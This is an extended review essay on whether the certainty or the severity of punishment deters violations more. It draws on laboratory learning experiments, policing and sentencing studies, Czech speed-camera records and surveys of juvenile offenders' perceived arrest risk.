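At 10% detection, fining early violations barely helped, even though the enforcer had enough fines. The learners broke the rule about 430 times in 800 choices, so the enforcer would have caught about 43 violations, and it could fine 200. Each violation still lost the learner a point on average, but the learners failed to learn this because most small samples contained no fine. Erev and colleagues put the detection rate needed for early fines to work at about 30%. The table shows only that it lies between 10% and 30%, and it would be different for a learner with a different sample size.

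The last column shows the opposite pattern, with fewer violations when fines were rare and heavy. This pattern comes from the cap of one fine per round, which lowered the expected penalty when detection was likely, so it isn't evidence that severity deters more. At 90% detection, about three of the four learners broke the rule in each round and only one paid, so the average fine per violation was about 1 point, less than the 2 points saved. At 10% detection, the cap hardly mattered, and the average fine stayed close to 3 points.

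### From simulated learners to students

Erev and colleagues repeated the main simulation with 80 students. In groups of four, the students chose 200 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always gave 1 point, and the other gave 3 points, or nothing if the computer punished the choice. Nobody told the students there was a rule, so the experiment tested what they learned from payoffs, without the influence of any feelings about cheating.

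Violations made up 67% of choices when the computer punished one violator per round, but only 8% when it punished every violation from the beginning. Punishing every violation also led to fewer punishments, 56 per group compared with more than 190, because students soon stopped breaking the rule.

This is strong evidence for punishing early and consistently, but not for underweighting. With an average of 2.7 violators per round and only one punishment, violators were caught about 37% of the time and earned 1.9 points on average, nearly twice what they would have earned by obeying. Breaking the rule was therefore the right choice as long as the others did too. The punishment was also the same size under both policies, so the expected punishment differed between them.

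The examination study covered seven undergraduate courses, each of which split its final exam between two rooms. In one room, chosen at random, invigilators drew a seating map as soon as the exam began, as was usual at the university. In the other, they waited 50 minutes. The map would help to prove a serious charge later, but drawing it kept invigilators busy when students might first try to look at a neighbour's paper. Erev and colleagues expected invigilators without this task to respond to early attempts by glancing at students, warning them and moving them to other seats.

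After the exam, students rated how much cheating there had been compared with other exams. The rating was lower in the room with the delayed map in all seven courses, and the average of the course means fell from 2.15 to 1.63. If the map made no difference, all seven ratings would be lower by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the ratings measured what students noticed or suspected, and the study didn't count the cheating or the warnings. This easy change of routine probably reduced cheating, and the frequency of mild punishment is a plausible reason.

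### When a heavier charge makes people less safe

A small, certain charge on one kind of bad behaviour can also push people towards a worse kind. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave 85 people three options. The safe option won 3 points 45% of the time and nothing otherwise. The moderately risky option usually won 2 points but had a 3% chance of an accident that lost 20 points. The very risky option usually won 1.5 points and had a 6% chance of the same accident. Participants saw the results of all three options after every choice. The experimenters then taxed wins on the moderately risky option.

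| | No tax | Tax of 0.4 | Tax of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe option | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| Chose the moderate risk | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Chose the high risk | 7% | 6% | 23% |
| Accidents per choice | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The lower tax moved people from the moderate-risk option to the safe one. The higher tax moved a few more to the safe option but also made many switch to the high-risk one, which cancelled most of the benefit. With a tax of 0.4, a win on the moderate-risk option still paid 1.6, slightly more than the 1.5 from the high-risk option. With a tax of 0.8 it paid 1.2, so the high-risk option gave the better result in 94% of rounds. The high-risk option was still worse on average (an expected value of 0.21, compared with 0.56), but only because it led to more accidents.

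People who recall only a few rounds will usually miss rare accidents. Yakobi and colleagues simulated learners who drew samples of up to nine past rounds, and these learners had more accidents with the higher tax than with the lower one. Simulated learners who used every past round had the fewest accidents with the higher tax. The small-sample model correctly predicts the direction of the participants' result, but the model that used every round matched their choices more closely over time, so neither fully describes the participants.

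A second experiment replaced the safe option with a sure payment. After the first 25 rounds, raising the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 increased the accident rate from 2.5% to 3.6% when the sure payment was 0.6, and from 1.9% to 2.3% when it was 1.35. Yakobi and colleagues had predicted that the higher tax would increase accidents in the first case and reduce them in the second. They had expected most people to learn from experience to choose the more generous sure payment, but after 25 rounds people still chose the high-risk option a third of the time.

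This result shows that frequent enforcement has limits when an enforcer can detect only the milder of two violations. It doesn't support rare, severe fines, because the higher tax was still small and frequent.

### Experiments in which severity deterred more

Other laboratory studies have found that people respond more to the size of a penalty than to its probability. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, had 139 Australian students decide whether to comply with a regulation in 30 rounds. Complying had a fixed cost, while violating cost nothing unless an inspection followed and led to a fine. Students read the inspection probability and the fine before each decision, and both changed from round to round, so nobody could gain experience of a single policy. One round, drawn at the end, determined the payment.

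Friesen compared rounds with the same expected fine but different combinations of inspection probability and fine size. When complying cost more than the expected fine, larger, less frequent fines led to much higher compliance. At an inspection probability of about 54%, raising the probability by one percentage point and lowering the fine to keep the expected fine constant reduced the chance of compliance by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points.

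Friesen cites two earlier experiments with similar results for students. In Anderson and Stafford (2003), players contributed to a shared fund and risked punishment if they held back. Their contributions responded more to the severity of the punishment than to its probability. Block and Gerety (1995) studied illegal collusion and found that students responded more to fines, while prisoners responded more to the probability of detection. Murphy and Stranlund (2007) raised the probability while keeping the expected penalty the same and found no difference in compliance.

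Friesen's individual rounds show where the advantage came from. In the rounds below, complying always cost 5 dollars.

| Expected fine | 10% inspected | 20% inspected | 30% inspected | 40% inspected | 60% inspected | 80% inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% complied | 19% | | | | |
| 4 | | 33% | | 49% | 17% | 17% |
| 6 | | | 79% | | 81% | 68% |

With an expected fine of 4, compliance rose by 16 points when inspections went from 20% to 40%, even though the fine had halved. It then fell by 32 points when inspections rose to 60%. The initial rise was weaker among the 90 students who made no obvious errors elsewhere in the experiment. Still, all seven of Friesen's statistically significant results in favour of severity, in this table and in rounds with other costs, came from comparisons where both inspection rates were at least 40%.

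The fines at the right of the middle row were also very small. At an 80% inspection rate the fine was 5, the same as the cost of complying, so a student who broke the rule could do no worse than one who kept it. This is unavoidable when complying costs more than the expected fine, because the fine has to shrink towards the expected fine as inspection becomes nearly certain, and so falls below the cost of complying.

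In the first two rows, breaking the rule also paid on average, so only students who disliked risk had a reason to comply. This was also true in the other rounds behind Friesen's main estimate. When complying cost less than the expected fine, as in the last row, violations lost money on average and the advantage of severity largely disappeared. Of six comparisons, four showed no significant difference, one favoured certainty and one favoured severity. Friesen's main result is therefore mostly about violations that are profitable on average, whereas the rare-fine problem concerns violations that are unprofitable but look profitable to a learner.

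### What could explain the difference

Teodorescu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how people learn the odds. Severity deters more in the usual experiments, where people read the odds and decide once, but frequency deters more when people experience the enforcement repeatedly. This fits the gap between described and sampled gambles, and some evidence suggests that people respond strongly to small stated odds. In *The role of perceived risk on dishonest decision making during a pandemic*, 270 people filled in a form to claim a payment and could lie on it. The share who gave at least one dishonest answer was 40% when the stated probability of detection was zero, 29% when it was 1 in 100, and 19% when it was 1 in 10. The first percentage point had about as much effect as the next nine, although with 90 people in each group the first drop could be due to chance.

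But a rare penalty doesn't always deter people who have read the odds. In the version of Roth and colleagues' game where the responsible option was completely safe, only 15% of people chose it in the first round, before they had seen any results, and an average of 9% chose it over all 60 rounds. The people, payoffs and stated odds stayed the same, so only experience changed. Experience made little difference because most people had ignored the penalty from the start. This comparison covers only the rare penalty, so it can't show whether experience reverses the ranking of two policies.

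The range of inspection rates has better support. Friesen compared rates of 20%, 40% and 60% using the same students and the same expected fine, and told them the odds each time. Teodorescu and colleagues compared low and moderate rates when people learned from experience. In both settings, more frequent inspection worked better at low rates than at moderate ones. However, Friesen's evidence at the low end comes mainly from one comparison, in which the fine also fell from four times the cost of complying to twice that cost.

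Risk aversion could explain Friesen's results by itself. She measured it with a separate set of lotteries, and 83% of the students were risk averse. Compliance was six or seven points higher for each additional safe choice a student made in the lotteries. But cautious people should comply more under any combination of probability and fine. If caution produces the advantage of severity, that advantage should be larger among the more cautious students, and Friesen's model doesn't test for that. Block and Gerety's prisoners and students responded differently to fines, but they also differed in many other ways, and the study found no difference in their attitudes to risk when it asked them about hypothetical risks.

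Risk aversion also predicts the wrong result for the experiments in which frequent small fines deterred cheating better. A risk-averse person should fear the rare, large fine more, yet the students and online workers in Teodorescu and colleagues' experiments cheated more under it. They are unlikely to have enjoyed risk while Friesen's students avoided it. More likely, risk aversion matters when people work out a choice from stated odds, and has less effect when the experiences they recall contain no fine.

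A single experiment could separate the three explanations. Each violation would earn 0.4 and carry an expected fine of 1, as in the running example, for an average loss of 0.6. Some people would face either a 2% chance of losing 50 or a 20% chance of losing 5, and others either a 40% chance of losing 2.5 or an 80% chance of losing 1.25. Within each pair of fines, half the people would read the odds, and half would see results after every round instead of only at the end. Everyone would first choose among lotteries to measure their attitude to risk.

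If people recall about five past violations, those who see results should break the rule 90% of the time when the chance of a fine is 2%, 33% when it is 20%, 8% when it is 40%, and 1% when it is 80%. Reading the odds should make little difference to them after the first few rounds. If risk aversion determines their choices, the larger fine should deter violations more in both pairs, especially among cautious participants. Another group could read another participant's complete record of fines, matched to the true odds, before choosing. If this group also broke the rule under the rare fine, it could not be because they had never encountered the fine.

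## Why certainty appears to deter crime more than severity

Criminologists can't assign burglars a 2% or a 20% chance of arrest, so they compare places and periods in which enforcement changed for other reasons. Most have concluded that certainty deters crime more than severity. In *Deterrence*, Nagin (2017) restates his 2013 review of this research and narrows the conclusion to say that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment that follows.

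### Which certainty the evidence is about

An offender goes to prison only if the police catch them, a prosecutor charges them, a court convicts them and a judge chooses prison. The certainty of prison is the product of those four probabilities. If each is 50%, the certainty of prison is about 6%, and raising any one of them to 60% increases it to 7.5%. An offender who cares only about prison should respond the same way whichever probability changes.

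Almost all the good evidence concerns the first of the four, the chance of being caught. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) found little research on the deterrent effect of prosecution or sentencing. The studies of conviction it found dated from the 1970s and ignored the possibility that crime affects conviction rates. Nagin therefore doesn't accept the certainty principle as a defence of mandatory prison terms. Such laws make prison more certain for people the police have already caught, and policing studies don't test whether that deters anyone.

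Researchers usually report an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for a 1% increase in police. Durlauf and Nagin put most estimates for total crime at around −0.3, so 10% more police means about 3% less crime. The effect on violent crime is often larger. Two of the studies they cite found elasticities of about −1 for violent crime and −0.3 for property crime, although a technical error in one led to a dispute over its results. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews the economic research and reports considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. In separate work on US cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated an elasticity of about −0.5, weighting each crime by its cost.

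Cities often hire police because crime is rising, which can hide the effect of the new officers. The most convincing studies therefore use changes in policing made for reasons unrelated to crime. When the terror alert level rose in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003, police presence increased by perhaps 50%, and crime fell by about 0.3% for each 1% increase in police presence. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less.

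Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible. A would-be robber who sees an occupied patrol car outside a liquor store will probably leave, so there is no crime and no arrest. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

Older studies used a cruder measure of certainty, prison admissions divided by recorded crimes. This measure can show a false deterrent effect when places record different shares of their crimes. Suppose two towns of equal size each have 10,000 crimes and 500 prison admissions, but one records 8,000 of the crimes and the other 5,000. Certainty appears to be about 6% in the first town and 10% in the second, and the second also appears to have less crime, although the towns differ only in their record-keeping.

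### Longer sentences that did deter

California's "three strikes" law set a minimum of 25 years in prison for a third serious offence. Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared people who had two convictions for serious offences with people who had also been tried for a second serious offence but were convicted of a lesser one. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the first group, who faced the 25-year minimum if convicted of another serious offence. Durlauf and Nagin point out that the second group may have had better lawyers, but they still find the result convincing. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.

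A second example comes from Italy, where a pardon in 2006 released thousands of prisoners early. Those who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the rest of their old sentence as well as the new one. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, found that each extra month of suspended sentence reduced the probability of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points. They estimated an elasticity of −0.74 over seven months, larger in magnitude than most of the police estimates.

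Other increases in severity had little apparent effect on crime. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, did not appear to reduce gun homicides. In Florida, young people did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. Hjalmarsson (2009) found that young American men did expect harsher treatment when they came under adult courts, as their estimates of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points. But the study found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Some earlier studies of gun laws also found no effect, but judges had not lengthened sentences under those laws, so offenders had nothing new to respond to.

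Nagin explains the mixed evidence on severity by diminishing returns. The first weeks of jail seem to deter strongly, while extra years on a long sentence seem to add little. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail led many more people to pay the court fines they owed.

### Comparing a year of prison with a point of probability

Comparing the deterrent effects of certainty and severity requires a common scale, which raw units don't provide. Suppose the same offender faces each of the two authorities from the running example and responds only to the expected penalty, p × F. Under the authority that catches 2% of violations and fines 50, one more percentage point of certainty adds 0.5 to the expected penalty and one more unit of fine adds 0.02, so certainty appears to be 25 times as powerful. Under the authority that catches 20% and fines 5, the figures are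 0.05 and 0.2, so severity appears to be four times as powerful.

The US National Institute of Justice, in a bulletin for lawmakers based on Nagin's 2013 essay, warns that even very severe punishment is ineffective when offenders think they are unlikely to be caught. This would be partly true even if offenders were perfectly rational, because raising a fine adds little to the expected penalty when the chance of being caught is small.

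Elasticities remove the problem of units, because a 10% increase in either p or F adds the same amount to the expected penalty. But the police studies measure the number of officers, and nobody knows exactly how much 10% more officers raise the chance of arrest. If the chance rises by 10%, the elasticity of crime with respect to certainty is −0.3, but if it rises by only 3%, the elasticity is −1. The California result similarly depends on how much the third strike raised the sentence people expected. If the expected sentence doubled, a 20% fall in arrests implies an elasticity of −0.32, and if it quadrupled, the elasticity is −0.16.

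Police estimates also cover all the crime in a city, including any reduction from holding people in custody, while the California and Italian estimates cover people with criminal records. In *Crime, deterrence and punishment revisited*, Bun and colleagues put certainty and severity into one model and allowed for the effect of crime on enforcement. They found that the risks of apprehension and conviction affected crime more than the expected severity of punishment did. Certainty therefore probably deters crime more than severity, at least where sentences are already long, but how much more is uncertain.

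Environmental enforcement offers a test of whether certainty deters more than severity when penalties are mostly financial. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave environmental managers at US chemical plants hypothetical fines with stated odds. The managers responded equally to the size and the likelihood of a fine. None of their plants had received a penalty in the previous two years.

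Earnhart and Friesen (2014) compared what 406 such plants actually discharged with what their permits allowed, using monthly records of suspended solids in their wastewater from 1996 to 2001. They measured certainty by the number of recent sanctions per month and severity by the average cost of a sanction. When both were at the top of their observed ranges, increasing either one reduced pollution, but increasing certainty reduced it more.

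This agrees with the research on crime, but few plants were in that position. Earnhart and Friesen also calculated how each plant would respond to sanctions against other plants. More frequent sanctions were associated with significantly more pollution in 70% of the monthly observations and significantly less in only 10%. Costlier sanctions were associated with significantly less pollution in 31% and never with significantly more. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that weak penalties can undermine managers' own willingness to comply. When they measured certainty by inspections instead of sanctions, neither certainty nor severity had a significant effect. The pattern is therefore fragile, and it doesn't support a general rule that certainty deters better than severity.

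### Explanations that do not involve learning

Becker's inference that offenders like risk rests on how a 10% increase in p or F changes the utility an offender expects to lose. Raising p by 10% always raises this expected loss by 10%, because the offender faces the same loss with a higher probability. The effect of raising the fine by 10% depends on the offender's attitude to risk.

Suppose the offender owns 100 and the fine rises by 10%, from 50 to 55. For a risk-averse offender whose utility is the square root of wealth, the utility lost to the fine rises from 2.93 to 3.29, or by 12%. For an offender who likes risk and whose utility is the square of wealth, it rises from 7,500 to 7,975, or by 6%. Raising the probability of punishment by 10% would raise the expected loss by 10% for both, so only the second offender is more sensitive to certainty than to severity. In a later lecture, Becker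 advised governments facing offenders who like risk to weigh the savings from a smaller police force against the deterrence they would lose.

The inference that offenders like risk assumes that they keep what they gained from the crime. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* shows that the inference fails if they can forfeit their gains or fail in the attempt. Consider a thief who steals 1,000 and, if caught, must return it and pay a fine of 1,000. Capture leaves the thief 2,000 worse off than escape. A 10% higher chance of capture raises the expected loss by 10%, but a 10% larger fine raises it by only 5%. The higher chance of capture therefore deters this thief more, even if the thief doesn't like risk.

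Social penalties that begin at arrest also make certainty deter more than severity. Someone who is arrested can lose a job or the respect of their family before a court has chosen a sentence, and Nagin suggests that these social penalties may far exceed the official punishment. If they make up three quarters of the total penalty, a 10% harsher sentence increases that total by only 2.5%. This explanation also accounts for Nagin's emphasis on apprehension, which a taste for risk does not. It implies that certainty should have less of an advantage among people whose reputation an arrest can no longer damage.

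Longer sentences may also add little deterrence because the extra years are served far in the future. Suppose an offender gives each year of a sentence 80% of the weight of the year before. Ten years in prison then count as much as 4.5 years at the first year's weight, and 20 years count as much as 4.9. Doubling the sentence makes the threat only 11% worse, while doubling the chance of prison makes it twice as bad. Durlauf and Nagin note that crime is more common among impulsive people, who may discount the future even more heavily.

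Prison may also become less painful over time, because prisoners adapt or because most of the damage to their lives happens early. The effects of sentence length alone can't distinguish this from discounting. A delay before the punishment begins would distinguish the two explanations, because it makes the whole sentence less frightening to an impatient offender but not to a patient one who expects to adapt. *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, which covers 41 police areas in England and Wales, reports that the speed of punishment affected theft, which is weak evidence for impatience. Either explanation is consistent with the success of short jail terms, but neither would give certainty an advantage over severity when the penalty is a fine due at once.

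A severe penalty also can't deter people who don't know about it. In the Italian, Californian and court-fine studies, people had good reason to know the penalty they faced, and they responded to it. Ignorance could therefore explain why harsher penalties failed to deter in some other studies, but not in Hjalmarsson's, where young men expected harsher treatment at 18 and apparently offended as much as before.

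In Friehe and colleagues' charity game, potential takers did not, on average, treat a heavier penalty as a sign that detection was more likely. Such an inference might make heavier penalties deter more. The full experiment put 675 people in groups of three. In one version, one player chose the penalty and a second chose the probability of detection. In another, a single player chose both, and in a third a computer drew the penalty at random.

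Higher penalties came with more detection only when a person had chosen the penalties. On average, potential takers' guesses about detection didn't change with the penalty, but individuals differed. About 34% expected more detection with higher penalties, 33% expected less, 20% expected no change, and 13% had no clear pattern. A government that raises penalties therefore can't rely on the public to assume that detection has also become more likely.

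The penalty still deterred people. In the version with two enforcers, Friehe and colleagues' estimates imply that, among those who expected a low probability of detection, 74% took the money when the penalty was 100 points, 48% when it was 700 and 32% when it was 1,300. These people knew the penalty and decided only once, with no earlier rounds to learn from. An explanation based on experience allows severity to have its largest effect in these conditions.

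### What experience alone predicts

The person in the earlier example recalls five past offences and offends unless one of them led to a penalty. Their chance of offending is (1 − p)^5, and the size of the penalty doesn't change it as long as one penalty outweighs the gains from five offences.

As with inspections in the laboratory, a one-percentage-point increase in p has the largest effect when p is low. Raising p from 2% to 3% cuts offending by 4.5 points, whereas raising it from 40% to 41% cuts it by only 0.6.

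The pattern reverses for proportional changes, which most crime studies report. Raising p by a tenth of its value reduces offending by about 1% when p is 2%, 3% when it is 6% and 12% when it is 20%. So an elasticity that shrinks at very low values of p is not evidence against this explanation. The model produces the common police elasticity of −0.3 if p is about 6% and 10% more police means a 10% higher p. Neither assumption comes from data, so this only shows that reliance on small samples could produce an effect of the right size.

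The explanation also requires people to offend repeatedly and see what happens. Somebody planning a first murder has no earlier murders to recall, so the certainty advantage should be weak for serious crimes that people commit only once. A new policy should also take time to affect people who have never been punished. If somebody has committed 20 burglaries without arrest, a rise in p can't change that record until the police catch them. They might learn sooner from the arrests of friends, but then they are no longer relying on their own experience.

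Offenders also learn about certainty more often than about severity, because every offence shows them whether they escape punishment, but only a punished offence shows them what the punishment is like. If the probability of punishment, p, is 2%, they experience the punishment about once in every 50 offences.

The table shows where the explanations disagree.

| Explanation | Does it favour certainty for a one-off crime? | Does it favour certainty for a fine due at once? | Which certainty matters? |
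|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for risk | Yes | Yes | Of the penalty |
| Discounting or diminishing pain | Yes, if the sentence is long | No | Of prison |
| Lost gains or social costs of arrest | Yes | Yes | Of being caught |
| Ignorance of penalties | Yes | Only if people don't know the fine | Of whatever offenders can observe |
| Reliance on small samples | No | Yes | Of penalties the offender has met |

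### How much of the finding experience can explain

Learning from experience requires repetition, and many crimes are committed by repeat offenders. Durlauf and Nagin cite a study of boys born in Philadelphia in 1945, in which 6% of the boys accounted for more than half of the group's arrests up to age 18. Half of the people facing felony charges in the 75 largest US cities had at least five earlier arrest charges. People who offend this often could plausibly judge the risk by a few recent crimes they got away with, even after several arrests.

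Studies of police numbers are poor evidence that offenders underweight rare penalties when they learn from experience. A robber who walks away from a patrol car is responding to something he can see, at a moment when the chance of arrest is close to 100%, and he doesn't need to remember any past punishment to do so. In Washington, crime was lower during high terror alerts, when there were extra police, and these alerts came and went four times in 17 months. Offenders who had to learn about the extra police from their own arrests would probably have responded more slowly.

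If offenders learn from experience, certainty should affect theft, which people often repeat, more than serious violence. The evidence from comparing types of crime is mixed. Police numbers usually affect violence more. In England and Wales, however, higher detection rates were associated with less theft and burglary but not with less violence. Detection rates are closer than police numbers to what offenders learn by offending, so this result fits the experience explanation better. It could also mean that violent offenders act in anger and think little about arrest.

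Cases in which harsher penalties did deter crime are a more serious problem for this explanation. The former prisoners in Italy and the people with two strikes in California had all experienced punishment. If they had considered only whether a few offences they remembered had been punished, the length of the next sentence would have made no difference. It did, so a threat that people know about and that applies to them personally can influence even experienced offenders.

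Surveys of beliefs don't settle whether offenders underweight the risk of arrest. Durlauf and Nagin report that people adjust their estimates of this risk after being caught or escaping, but that most still overestimate it. As in the gambling experiments, people's choices can differ from their stated judgments, so an offender could overestimate the risk in a survey but neglect it when deciding whether to commit a crime. Estimates of total crime can't show whether this happens.

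Durlauf and Nagin suggest almost the opposite psychological explanation. People tend to overweight small probabilities, so the first few percentage points of extra risk may have an especially large effect, which could explain why concentrated patrols work. But when the expected penalty stays the same, overweighting makes the rare, heavy fine the stronger deterrent. If an offender treats a 2% chance of a fine of 50 as 6%, and a 20% chance of a fine of 5 as 25%, the rare fine counts as 3 and the frequent one as 1.25.

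Learning from experience is most plausible as an explanation for minor offences that people commit often and are seldom caught for, and it may well add to the effect of certainty there. But visible patrols deter people without any learning. Extra years on a long sentence achieve little, which can be explained by people giving less weight to the distant future or by each added year hurting less than the one before. The main studies behind the certainty principle could have produced much the same results even if no offender underweighted rare penalties.

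## What drivers, offenders and taxpayers learn from being caught or missed

Records that follow the same people over time can show how being punished, or escaping punishment, changes their behaviour. Crime totals can't be used for this because they don't separate offenders who have been punished from those who have always escaped. The most detailed records come from speed cameras that log every passing car, whether or not its owner gets a ticket.

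### Speeding tickets near Prague

In 2014 the Czech town of Ricany, just outside Prague, began using speed cameras on five commuter roads. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) analysed four years of records covering 26 million rides by more than 1.3 million cars. The cameras measure each car's average speed over several hundred metres. They don't flash, so drivers learn they were caught only when the ticket arrives by post.

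The fine was about $39 for driving up to 20 km/h over the limit and about $82 for 20 to 40 km/h over. The police secretly tolerated measured speeds less than 14 km/h over the limit, but almost always sent a ticket for anything faster. Only about 2% of the rides above the limit were fast enough for a ticket. That matches the lower catch rate in the running example, except that these drivers controlled their own risk by choosing their speed.

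A ticket didn't change the penalty for the next offence. Fines did not rise with earlier tickets, insurers did not hear about them, and nobody lost a licence. So a driver who already knew the odds had no reason to slow down after paying. If drivers did slow down, they had probably learned something from the ticket.

Fast drivers get more tickets, so to compare similar drivers, Dušek and Traxler took each car's highest speed over four months and compared cars just above the 14 km/h cutoff with cars just below it. Drivers didn't know the cutoff and could hardly have aimed for a precise average speed, so chance largely determined which side they fell on. Only about 80% of the later rides by cars above the cutoff came after a ticket, because tickets took time to arrive and some vehicles were exempt, but Dušek and Traxler allowed for this in their estimates.

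A ticket cut the share of rides above the speed limit from about 30% to 20% over the next four months. The share fast enough for another ticket fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, and average speed fell by 1.5 km/h.

Dušek and Traxler then followed 16,407 cars before and after their first ticket. They left out the ride that led to the ticket, because it was speeding by definition and would have exaggerated the drop. The share of rides above the limit fell by 7.4 percentage points in the first week and soon settled about 10 points below its earlier level. Among 4,291 cars that passed the cameras regularly, the share showed no sign of rising again over the next two years.

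The records identify cars, not drivers, so they may understate how much the ticketed driver slowed down. Company cars slowed less than private cars in the first three to five weeks, then largely caught up. This makes sense if a ticket sent to a company takes time to reach the driver.

### What the drivers learned

The drivers did not learn where the cutoff was. Rides at 14 to 21 km/h over the limit fell by about half, but so did rides at 7 to 14 km/h over, which never led to a ticket. Dušek and Traxler call this coarse updating, meaning that one ticket makes a driver expect a penalty at any speed above the limit. After being caught, these drivers acted as if the penalty applied to more rides than it did, which is the opposite of underweighting. Slowing down also kept them from discovering the tolerance, much as in the hot stove effect.

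Reliance on small samples can explain the size of the drop but not how long it lasted. The 4,291 regular cars averaged 231 recorded rides over 30 months. If they broke the limit as often as the cars in the main sample, they did so about 12 times in the six months before the ticket and 31 times in the two years after. A driver who recalls five of the first 12 speeding rides at random has a 35% chance of remembering the ticket, which would produce roughly the observed fall of a third. Two years later, the ticketed ride is one of 43, and the chance of recalling it is 11%. Most of the effect should have disappeared by then, but none of it had.

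The cameras may explain why, because they are easy to see and Dušek and Traxler suggest that they could serve as constant reminders. A driver approaching one is likely to think of the ticket rather than five random earlier trips. People in the gambling experiments had nothing to remind them of a particular past loss.

Escaping a ticket may have encouraged faster driving. Cars went gradually faster from ride to ride before their first ticket, which Dušek and Traxler see as consistent with learning from speeding without consequences. But this sample contains only cars that eventually went fast enough to be caught, which could explain part of the increase. Drivers who went slightly over the limit without a ticket were also right to conclude that the police would tolerate it.

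About 17.5% of the ticketed cars later received a second ticket. In the first ten weeks after the first ticket, the share of these cars' rides above the limit fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Their drivers slowed further after the second ticket. They may have given the first ticket little weight, or may have tried to learn exactly how fast they could go without being ticketed. But this group includes only drivers who sped again, which makes their response to the first ticket look weaker.

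The evidence suggests that most drivers learn in the ordinary way from very little information. Fewer than 4% of the cars ever received a ticket, so the first ticket surprised most owners who got one. They responded strongly to it, although the real chance of detection at any given speed had not changed.

### Whether a larger fine teaches more

The higher fine began at a measured speed of 23 km/h over the limit, so Dušek and Traxler also compared cars on either side of that cutoff. They found no statistically significant difference in later speeding between drivers who got the larger fine and those who got the smaller one. Traxler concludes in Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers* that the amount of the fine does not matter for the change in behaviour.

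The data don't quite support such a strong conclusion. This comparison covered about 16,000 cars, compared with 225,000 at the lower cutoff, and all the estimates pointed towards less speeding after the larger fine. In light traffic, when drivers could choose their speed more freely, the larger fine reduced the share of rides above the limit by a further 8 percentage points, though this estimate was only weakly significant.

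The comparison shows that the first ticket taught drivers most of what they were going to learn, regardless of the size of the fine. It doesn't test whether doubling the fine for everyone would deter more speeding, because both groups faced the same future fines and differed only in what they had already paid.

A larger penalty could still change how likely people think they are to be caught. *Does the Severity of Sanctions Influence Learning about Enforcement Policy?* describes a laboratory game in which players could take money and had to learn whether the probability of detection was high or low. Some offenders received a severe sanction and others a mild one. If the size of a sanction is unrelated to the probability of detection, a perfect learner should draw the same conclusion from both. But severity influenced how players learned, so the result from Ricany may not hold everywhere.

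### How an arrest changes the perceived risk

Speeding records show behaviour but not beliefs. In studies of crime, researchers have repeatedly asked young people how likely they think arrest is, as their histories of crime and arrest grew. *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (Lochner, 2007) used two such datasets and found that young men who committed crimes without being arrested lowered their estimates of the risk, while those who were arrested raised them. People in places with higher official arrest rates also gave higher estimates. However, respondents' estimates did not change with what happened to random other people or with conditions in their neighbourhood, so their own record seems to have mattered most.

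Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, measured how much an arrest changes offenders' estimates of their risk of arrest. They used the Pathways to Desistance study, which followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a conviction, nearly always for a felony. In their model, each person combines an earlier belief with new evidence, which is the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes the person reports. They found that someone who commits one crime and is arrested estimates the risk 6.3% higher than if they had escaped arrest. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, put the average increase at about 5% divided by the number of crimes committed.

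Suppose a young man thinks the chance of arrest is 40% and gives new evidence a weight of 6.3%, treating the estimate as percentage points. His new belief is

0.937 × old belief + 0.063 × (arrests ÷ crimes)

If he commits one crime, his estimate rises to 43.8% if the police arrest him and falls to 37.5% if they don't. If he commits ten crimes and the police arrest him for one, he observes an arrest rate of 10%, so his estimate falls to 38.1% even though he was arrested.

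If arrests really follow one crime in ten, the offender started with far too high an estimate and experience has moved it closer to the truth, so the drop in his estimate isn't underweighting. The arrest still had an effect, because without it his estimate would have fallen slightly further. Durlauf and Nagin conclude that most people overestimate the risk, which suggests that many offenders are in this position.

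A weight of 6.3% is also about right for a perfect learner whose original belief rests on 15 earlier crimes, since the next crime is then a sixteenth of the evidence. If the belief rests on 60 crimes, the next one should get a weight of only 1.6%. Anwar and Loughran likewise found that experienced offenders responded less to an arrest than inexperienced ones. An experienced offender who seems to disregard an arrest may therefore just have a lot of other evidence.

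Like the speeding drivers, the young offenders generalised from one penalty to others. An arrest for an aggressive crime also raised their estimate of the risk of being caught for crimes that bring in money, though perhaps by slightly less than for aggressive crimes.

### From changed beliefs to changed behaviour

Beliefs matter for deterrence only if people act on them. Loughran and colleagues report that offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose from 30% to 90%, and fell faster above 90%. Below 30%, changes in perceived risk made little difference. After five undetected crimes in a row, the young man in the example would estimate his risk at 28.9%, just below that 30% threshold.

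This is the closest the crime data come to showing underweighting, because people reported a risk and behaved as if it didn't matter. A simpler explanation is that the crimes were worth committing even at the higher risk. If somebody gains 30 units from a crime and loses 100 if convicted, the crime is worth committing at any risk below 30%, so reducing the risk from 25% to 15% shouldn't change what they do. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each crime was worth to the offender.

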